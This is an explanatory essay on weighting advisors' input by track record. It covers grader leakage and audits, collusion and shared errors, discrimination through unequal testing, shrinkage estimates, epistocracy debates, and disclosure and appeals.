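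The factor of 2 arises because an advisor can exploit a grader in two ways. Suppose an advisor gets $1 for correctly predicting whether an AI grader will call a project a success. A clean grader would call it a success half the time.

- If a confident report raises the chance of a "success" verdict to 55%, the advisor gains five cents by writing one. Here the advisor manipulates the grader.
- If the grader is biased and says "success" 55% of the time whatever the report, predicting success earns 55 cents and predicting failure earns 45. The advisor gains ten cents by pandering to the bias.

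Higher pay therefore keeps advisors honest only if the grader is clean enough. Suppose that with a clean grader and payments of up to $1, honesty earns nine cents more than lying. If ε is 0.03, the leak costs up to six cents, leaving at least three. Paying seven times as much raises that to at least 21 cents, enough to keep an advisor honest who would gain 20 cents from a bad decision. If ε is 0.05, the leak can cost ten cents, more than the reward for honesty. Higher pay then no longer guarantees honesty, and it may increase what an advisor earns by pandering to the grader.

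Auditing a random share of cases with the clean grader can help. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the advisor's interest in the decision is worth two cents. Auditing more than 30% of cases then guarantees that the advisor does best by being honest, but 20% is too few for that guarantee. Advisors must not be able to affect their chance of an audit, or they will lie only when an audit is unlikely.

A company without a clean grader can still estimate the leak by rerunning its grader with a randomly chosen report in place of the advisor's and seeing how much the verdict changes. Della Penna proves that the leak measured this way is at most twice the smallest that any clean comparison could give. Such tests can show that a leak exists but can't prove that it is small, because some untested report might have a larger effect. To guarantee a small leak, the company has to design for it, for example by adding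 enough random noise that no report changes the probability of any verdict by more than 3%, which would keep ε below 0.03. The noise would also make good advice harder to recognize.

Combining several graders is not necessarily safer. Suppose two verdicts each look like a fair coin toss whatever the advisor does, but always match after an honest report and always differ after a false one. If the payment depends on whether they match, the advisor controls it completely, but checking each verdict separately would not reveal this.

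Separation matters more as the number of advisors grows. Suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer, each advisor has an independent clue that is right 70% of the time, and the decision-maker follows the majority. If everyone's pay depends only on the group's decision and the outcome, one advisor's lie can change that pay only when the others are tied. The alternative is to pay each advisor for agreeing with the majority of the others. With payments between 0 and 1, Della Penna's formulas give the following figures.

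| Advisors | Most that a lie can cost under group pay | Cost of a lie when the others' majority sets the grade |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 51 | 0.001 | 0.40 |

### Collusion and shared mistakes

The last column of the table assumes that advisors don't coordinate. If 26 of the 51 agree to say "yes" every time, they will almost always match the majority of the others, whatever the truth is, and an honest advisor who says "no" will always be marked wrong. One person with 26 accounts could do the same, and leaving out each account's own vote would not prevent this. Della Penna lists collusion and duplicate identities among the problems that separating decisions from grades does not solve.

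Shared mistakes do the same damage without any agreement. Twenty-six copies of one language model may misread a question in the same way, and so may people who learned from the same flawed textbook. If the model that grades the answers shares their error, its verdict can be wrong even when no report influences it.

No formula that uses only the ratings can reliably distinguish a correct minority from a confused one, because both can produce the same pattern of votes. The grader needs some evidence from outside the group, though perhaps not much. In the example of the five raters, independently checking four of the eight hard answers would be enough to expose the problem, since the experts would get all four right and the others none.

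## Whether track-record weights are fair

Even when the grader has a reliable answer key, an advisor with a low weight may ask why others should have more influence. The argument for track-record weights has four premises:

1. The score measures the advisor's accuracy.
2. Past accuracy predicts accuracy on the next question.
3. Accuracy is what should earn influence on this question.
4. Unequal influence is then justified to the advisors and to the people the decision affects.

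The evidence that weighting helps expert panels and forecasting tournaments supports the first two premises for questions similar to the graded ones. It doesn't support the other two, because it comes from factual questions and measures only how good the answers were.

### Equal opportunity to be tested

Scores can misrepresent accuracy because advisors differ in how hard the questions they answer are, how much their warnings change events, and how often people follow their advice.

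Advisors have equal opportunity to be tested if the decision-maker is equally likely to try each one's advice and grade it on comparable questions until the evidence shows that one is better. This requires almost no sacrifice for forecasts of events that nobody influences, but it requires a large one when the AI can test advice only by acting on it.

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) shows that unequal testing can cause lasting discrimination even if nobody is prejudiced. In its model, firms take turns hiring, and each picks one worker from candidates belonging to two equally skilled groups. The firms share records of past hires and estimate separately for each group how qualifications relate to performance. If the first few minority hires happen to do badly, firms underrate later minority candidates, hire few or none, and so don't discover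 the mistake.

When each firm sees one candidate from each group, the error tends to correct itself, because the majority candidate is sometimes weak enough for the firm to hire the minority candidate. This seldom happens if there are many majority candidates. Komiyama and Noda prove that permanent exclusion is a substantial risk when a single minority candidate competes with more than log₂ N others, where N is the number of hires (about ten others for 1,000 hires). An AI that estimated accuracy separately by background could make the same mistake if it consulted ten bank economists for every one from a trade union. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a similar "learning trap" in markets where customers rely on ratings.

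One remedy is to choose whom to test by an optimistic estimate, which raises an advisor's success rate more when there is less evidence. For example, an AI could add two standard errors to each rate. An advisor with 6 successes in 10 tries would get 0.91 and one with 68 in 100 would get 0.77, so the AI would try the less-tested advisor next. Firms in the model have no reason to do this, since each hires only once, so Komiyama and Noda propose a subsidy that ends when there are enough data.

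They also study the Rooney Rule, which began in American football and requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. The rule can end the exclusion if interviews are informative enough, but some stronger majority candidates lose places. In their simulations, using the rule for 100 hires and then dropping it made hiring both fairer and more efficient. These results depend on the groups being equally skilled. If they aren't, fairness and efficiency can conflict.

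Testing advisors equally can also conflict with avoiding harm today. Suppose an AI tosses a coin to choose between an advisor who is right 70% of the time and one who is right 60% of the time. Over 200 decisions, it makes about ten more mistakes than if it had always followed the better advisor. Tossing a coin is fair to the advisors, but the people harmed by those mistakes may not have agreed to take part in a test.

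*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) calculates how much a strict fairness standard slows learning. The standard requires that, with high probability, an algorithm never favors one option over another unless the favored option's expected result is better. Always choosing the best option would meet this standard, but an algorithm that is still learning which option is best has to treat options alike until the data separate them. With k options, ordinary algorithms can guarantee reasonable results after a number of rounds proportional to k, while fair ones may need a number proportional to k³. For ten advisors, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 rounds instead of ten.

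*Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* (2017) takes a more modest approach, testing the options equally at first and choosing on merit afterwards. Even then, an algorithm designed only to find the best option can be unfair to the runner-up. In an experiment in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* (2021), standard algorithms eventually chose one option almost every time, although another was only slightly worse.

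The decision-maker must also choose who bears the risk of a test. Suppose doctors are unsure about a drug that in fact cures half of all patients. Group A has an alternative that cures 60%, and group B has one that cures 90%. Each test results in 0.1 fewer cures on average in group A and 0.4 fewer in group B, so the plan that loses the fewest cures tests the drug only on group A. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) proves this for a general version of the example and looks for fairer ways to divide the burden. In medicine, any such testing also conflicts with the duty to treat each patient as well as possible, as *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) points out.

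### How many cases a track record needs

Suppose one advisor is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and each gets n yes-or-no questions of equal difficulty. The difference between their success rates averages 0.1 and has a standard error of

√((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)/n) = √(0.45/n).

The better advisor has a 95% chance of being ahead only when the 0.1 difference between the advisors is at least 1.645 standard errors, which requires about 122 cases each. A conventional statistical test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 350 each. After only ten cases each, the worse advisor is ahead 24% of the time and tied 17% of the time.

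Scoring both advisors on the same questions can greatly reduce the number of cases needed to tell them apart. If the better advisor is right whenever the other one is, and also in another 10% of cases, 29 shared cases give a 95% chance of seeing the difference. If their errors are independent, sharing questions doesn't reduce the number needed.

Luck is a bigger problem when there are many advisors. Among 1,000 advisors who are all right 60% of the time, about 16 will get at least 17 out of 20 questions right. An AI that promoted these top scorers would be promoting advisors who are no better than the rest.

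A grader can limit the influence of luck by shrinking each advisor's score toward the average. If an advisor has been right c times out of n, the estimate is

(m·a + c)/(m + n),

where a is the average accuracy of all advisors and m determines how strongly the average counts. When advisors' true accuracies vary little, a high score is more likely to be luck, so m should be larger. If the true accuracies average 65% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a standard formula gives m = 0.65 × 0.35/0.05² − 1 = 90. The table uses the log-odds weights from the first section.

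| Record | Raw success rate | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graded cases | None | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 72 of 90 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 720 of 900 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.30 |

Without shrinkage, the advisor with 9 out of 10 would have a weight of 2.20, more than anyone else in the table. With shrinkage, that advisor has only slightly more influence than a newcomer. Shrinkage is suited to deciding how much to trust advice now, and the optimistic estimate is better for choosing whose advice to test next.

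Shrinking toward the average of an advisor's group raises a fairness problem. Suppose union economists have been right 60% of the time and bank economists 68%. A new union economist would start with a weight of 0.41 and a new bank economist with 0.75, only because of other people's records. This might improve accuracy if the difference is real, but it could also start the kind of exclusion that Komiyama and Noda describe. Shrinking everyone toward the same average avoids this problem but loses some accuracy.

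Old cases also become less relevant as conditions change, especially once people act on an advisor's forecasts. The grader can give recent cases more weight, but the score then rests on less evidence. If a case loses half its weight for every 42 newer ones, the score never contains more information than 122 equally weighted cases. At one graded case a week, collecting 122 cases takes more than two years. If the advisor's subject changes faster than that, the AI may never be able to tell a 70% advisor from a 60% one, and it should give them nearly equal weights.

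### Forecasts and preferences

A rater who says "I prefer the shorter answer" is reporting a preference, not making a forecast, so no later event can show that the rater was wrong. Comparing the rating with the majority's measures how typical the rater's taste is, and using that as a track record gives people with unusual tastes less influence. A developer could instead ask raters to predict which answer most users will prefer. The developer can score those predictions, but the score should affect only how much weight the rater's predictions about users get.

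Recommendations usually combine forecasts with values. Suppose a moderate storm has a 10% chance of causing a flood if the barrier stays open and a 2% chance if it closes. A homeowner and a ship's pilot agree on both numbers. Closing the barrier stops shipping for a day, so it is worthwhile only if a flood is at least 12.5 times as bad as losing that day. The homeowner thinks a flood is 50 times as bad and recommends closing the barrier, while the pilot thinks it is five times as bad and recommends leaving it open.

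If the AI leaves the barrier open and credits the pilot whenever there is no flood, the pilot will look right in 90% of storms and the homeowner in 10%. After a few dozen storms, the pilot's preferences will decide almost everything, even though the two advisors never disagreed about the facts. The AI should collect the advisors' probabilities separately from their preferences, weight only the probabilities by track record, and give the people affected an equal say in how bad each outcome is.

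Facts and values are harder to separate when people disagree about which facts matter. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) imagines one candidate who would help the economy but weaken civil liberties, and another who would protect civil liberties but cause a recession. A test of economic knowledge seems relevant to this election, but a reasonable voter might think the difference on civil liberties is so important that knowing economics isn't necessary. For the same reason, choosing the questions for a track record is partly a value judgment.

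Even if moral questions have right answers and some people have better moral judgment than others, there is no answer key that people with different values would all accept. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) treats such reasonable disagreement about values as a central motivation for letting the public, not only experts, decide how AI should behave.

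### More votes for the competent

Reliable scores on factual questions don't settle whether people who know more should have more power over others, which philosophers have long debated. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed giving extra votes to educated citizens. Philosophers now use "epistocracy" for systems that give more political power to people with more knowledge.

In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund (2003) accepts for the sake of argument that some citizens are wiser than others and would use their power well. Estlund objects that political power needs a justification that no reasonable person could reject, and people reasonably disagree about who is wise. Education seems a less controversial standard, since an educated population probably governs itself better, but educated people may also share biases that outweigh what they have learned. Even if a government chose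 educated voters who matched the population by race, class and gender, someone could still reasonably suspect a bias that nobody knows how to measure.

Brennan replies that people have a right not to be ruled by the incompetent. A defendant shouldn't have to accept the verdict of a jury that ignored the evidence, and voters, like juries, impose decisions on others by force. On this view, society should take power away from people who are clearly incompetent, but it doesn't have to put experts in charge. Brennan concedes that reasonable people could object to any particular voting exam. For instance, someone who knows nothing about the candidates might vote well by copying a well-informed sister, yet fail the exam. Brennan still considers such an exam less unjust than letting everyone vote. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) goes further, arguing that Estlund's standard doesn't rule out extra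 votes at all.

Brennan's argument, applied to an AI's advisors, supports ignoring those who are clearly unreliable, but it offers much less support for giving the best advisor several times as much influence as a good one.

Ingham and Wiens make the objection about bias more precise in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*. They compare political knowledge to statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may have more heart disease than people who don't, because doctors prescribe the drugs to those at high risk. Similarly, knowledge may improve each voter's judgment even if the most knowledgeable voters have worse judgment on average.

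For example, suppose voters have a 60% chance of choosing the better policy before knowledge adds 10 percentage points and strong partisanship subtracts 15. If 80% of people who pass a knowledge test are strong partisans, compared with 10% of those who fail, the people who pass will be right 58% of the time and the others 58.5%. Ingham and Wiens claim only that nobody has good reason to rule out numbers like these.

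Their objection is weaker against a track record than against an exam, because a forecaster's score on real outcomes already reflects any harm the forecaster's biases do. But the problem returns if the AI grades advisors on one kind of question and uses the weights for another, such as scoring monthly inflation forecasts and then asking about the next 20 years. It also returns when nobody can say which option was best, as in many political decisions. Ingham and Wiens accept that engineers should choose between bridge designs, because the traits that go with engineering skill either don't affect that choice or, like conflicts of interest, can be controlled for.

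Equal weights aren't automatically justified either. Estlund argues that if claims about who knows better can't justify unequal votes, they can't justify equal votes. Defenders of equal votes need a different reason, such as equal respect. Landa and Pevnick (2019) defend representative democracy as a form of epistocracy. Elected officials have more power than other citizens, but they also have stronger reasons to become competent, since their decisions matter more and voters can hold them to account. Most advisors to an AI, though, don't have to answer to the people affected.

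### A proposal for weights from short quizzes

In *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, Manfredi (2026) proposes weighting people's votes on each yes-or-no issue by their scores on a short quiz. Participants write multiple-choice questions, review one another's questions and then answer a random selection that others wrote and reviewed. Wrong answers reduce the score, so guessing doesn't help on average. A formula turns each score into a weight with an upper limit.

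Manfredi proves that if people differ in accuracy, giving more weight to more accurate people raises the average quality of the group's evidence. Let p be a person's chance of being right and w(p) their weight, with weights averaging 1. The average signal is

E[w(p)(2p − 1)] = E[2p − 1] + Cov(w(p), 2p − 1),

where E means the average and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when more accurate people get more weight. If half the group is right 50% of the time and half 70%, equal weights give an average signal of 0.20. Weights proportional to accuracy raise it to 0.23. With 25 people, the approximation in the paper then gives the group an 88% chance of being right instead of 85%.

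A better average signal doesn't guarantee better decisions. In a group of 501 people, five might be right 70% of the time and the rest 60%. Giving all the weight to the five raises the average signal, but their majority is right only 84% of the time, while the majority of all 501 is almost always right. Manfredi acknowledges this gap and uses numerical calculations to show improvements in accuracy, but only for particular formulas and populations.

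The result also assumes that the question has a true answer, that people err independently and that they vote honestly. The proof assumes that the weights depend on people's real accuracy, but in practice they depend on quiz scores. On a ten-question quiz, someone who is right half the time has a 12% chance of outscoring someone who is right 70% of the time, and another 12% chance of tying, even if the quiz measures exactly the right skill. Manfredi leaves open whether people could manipulate the quiz, and says that greater accuracy does not by itself justify unequal influence.

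### When one AI weighs everyone's advice

A newspaper editor who unfairly distrusts a forecaster does limited damage, because other editors can still listen to the forecaster. An AI that advises millions of people would repeat the mistake with all of them. In the earlier lock-in example, the better of two advisors had an 18% chance of being permanently rejected after one unlucky try. If 20 people each tested the advisors separately, three or four would probably reject the better one, but the others would keep producing evidence of that advisor's skill. If a single AI decided for all 20, there would be an 18% chance that none of them would hear from the better advisor again.

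Centralization also has advantages. One AI can collect 122 graded cases much sooner than any of 20 people who keep separate records. Unlike the firms in Komiyama and Noda's model, it also benefits later from what it learns, so it has more reason to test neglected advisors. Whether a central weigher is fairer therefore depends largely on how much it tests them.

The AI that chooses which advice to try may also judge the results, so its mistakes can produce a track record that seems to justify them. Advisors who don't see their scores may not realize that their advice no longer counts.

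Deferring to a more competent system is supposed to make up for people's unreliable judgment. *Authority and Expertise* argues that this justifies an expert's authority only if obeying the expert doesn't bring back very similar problems. People who can't judge a policy may be equally unable to judge whether an AI has picked the right advisors. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) concludes that AI summaries of public opinion should help people understand what they think, and should not be binding.

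How much the fairness of track-record weights matters depends on whether people can refuse them. Steingrüber and Baum think the strongest argument for democratic control of AI is that, without it, some people may coerce others through how they design AI. But they say supporters of this argument must first show that users really are coerced. People can ignore an AI's restaurant recommendations if they dislike them, but they usually can't ignore its choice of medical advisors if their disability benefits depend on that choice.

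### Disclosure, appeal and outside audits

Mill thought people could accept others having more influence if they could understand the grounds for it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that AI decisions without understandable reasons seem arbitrary even when they are correct. It warns that government agencies undermine their authority if automation weakens their duty to give reasons, keep records and hear appeals.

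An advisor should at least be able to see the scoring formula, their own score, the number of graded cases behind it and how much the score changes their weight. An advisor learns much more from "You have 0.73 and the average newcomer has 0.62, based on ten cases" than from a rank. The people affected need a different explanation, which should include whose advice the AI followed and whether the disagreement was about facts or values.

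Community Notes is the clearest example of disclosure in a deployed system. X publishes the code and the ratings, which made the outside studies of conformity and sabotage possible. But publishing a formula that rewards agreement may encourage conformity, so disclosure is safer when the formula rewards honesty.

Appeals should let advisors challenge the facts behind a score. They might show that the grader recorded the wrong outcome, treated a preference as a forecast or ignored a condition attached to the advice. However, advisors will appeal only the verdicts that hurt them. Suppose an advisor is right 60% of the time and the grader records 5% of outcomes wrongly. The advisor's recorded success rate will average 59%. If the advisor successfully appeals every mistaken "wrong" but keeps every mistaken "right", that rate rises to 62%. An equally skilled advisor who never appeals stays at 59%.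 The grader can reduce this advantage by checking a random sample of verdicts that nobody challenged.

An outside auditor could count how often the AI tested each advisor, to see whether some never had a chance to build a record. The auditor could also rerun past decisions with equal weights. If only 2% of the decisions change, the AI could probably use equal weights without losing much. If many change, the auditor needs to find out which set of decisions was better. That is generally possible only if the AI made some choices at random and logged the probabilities.
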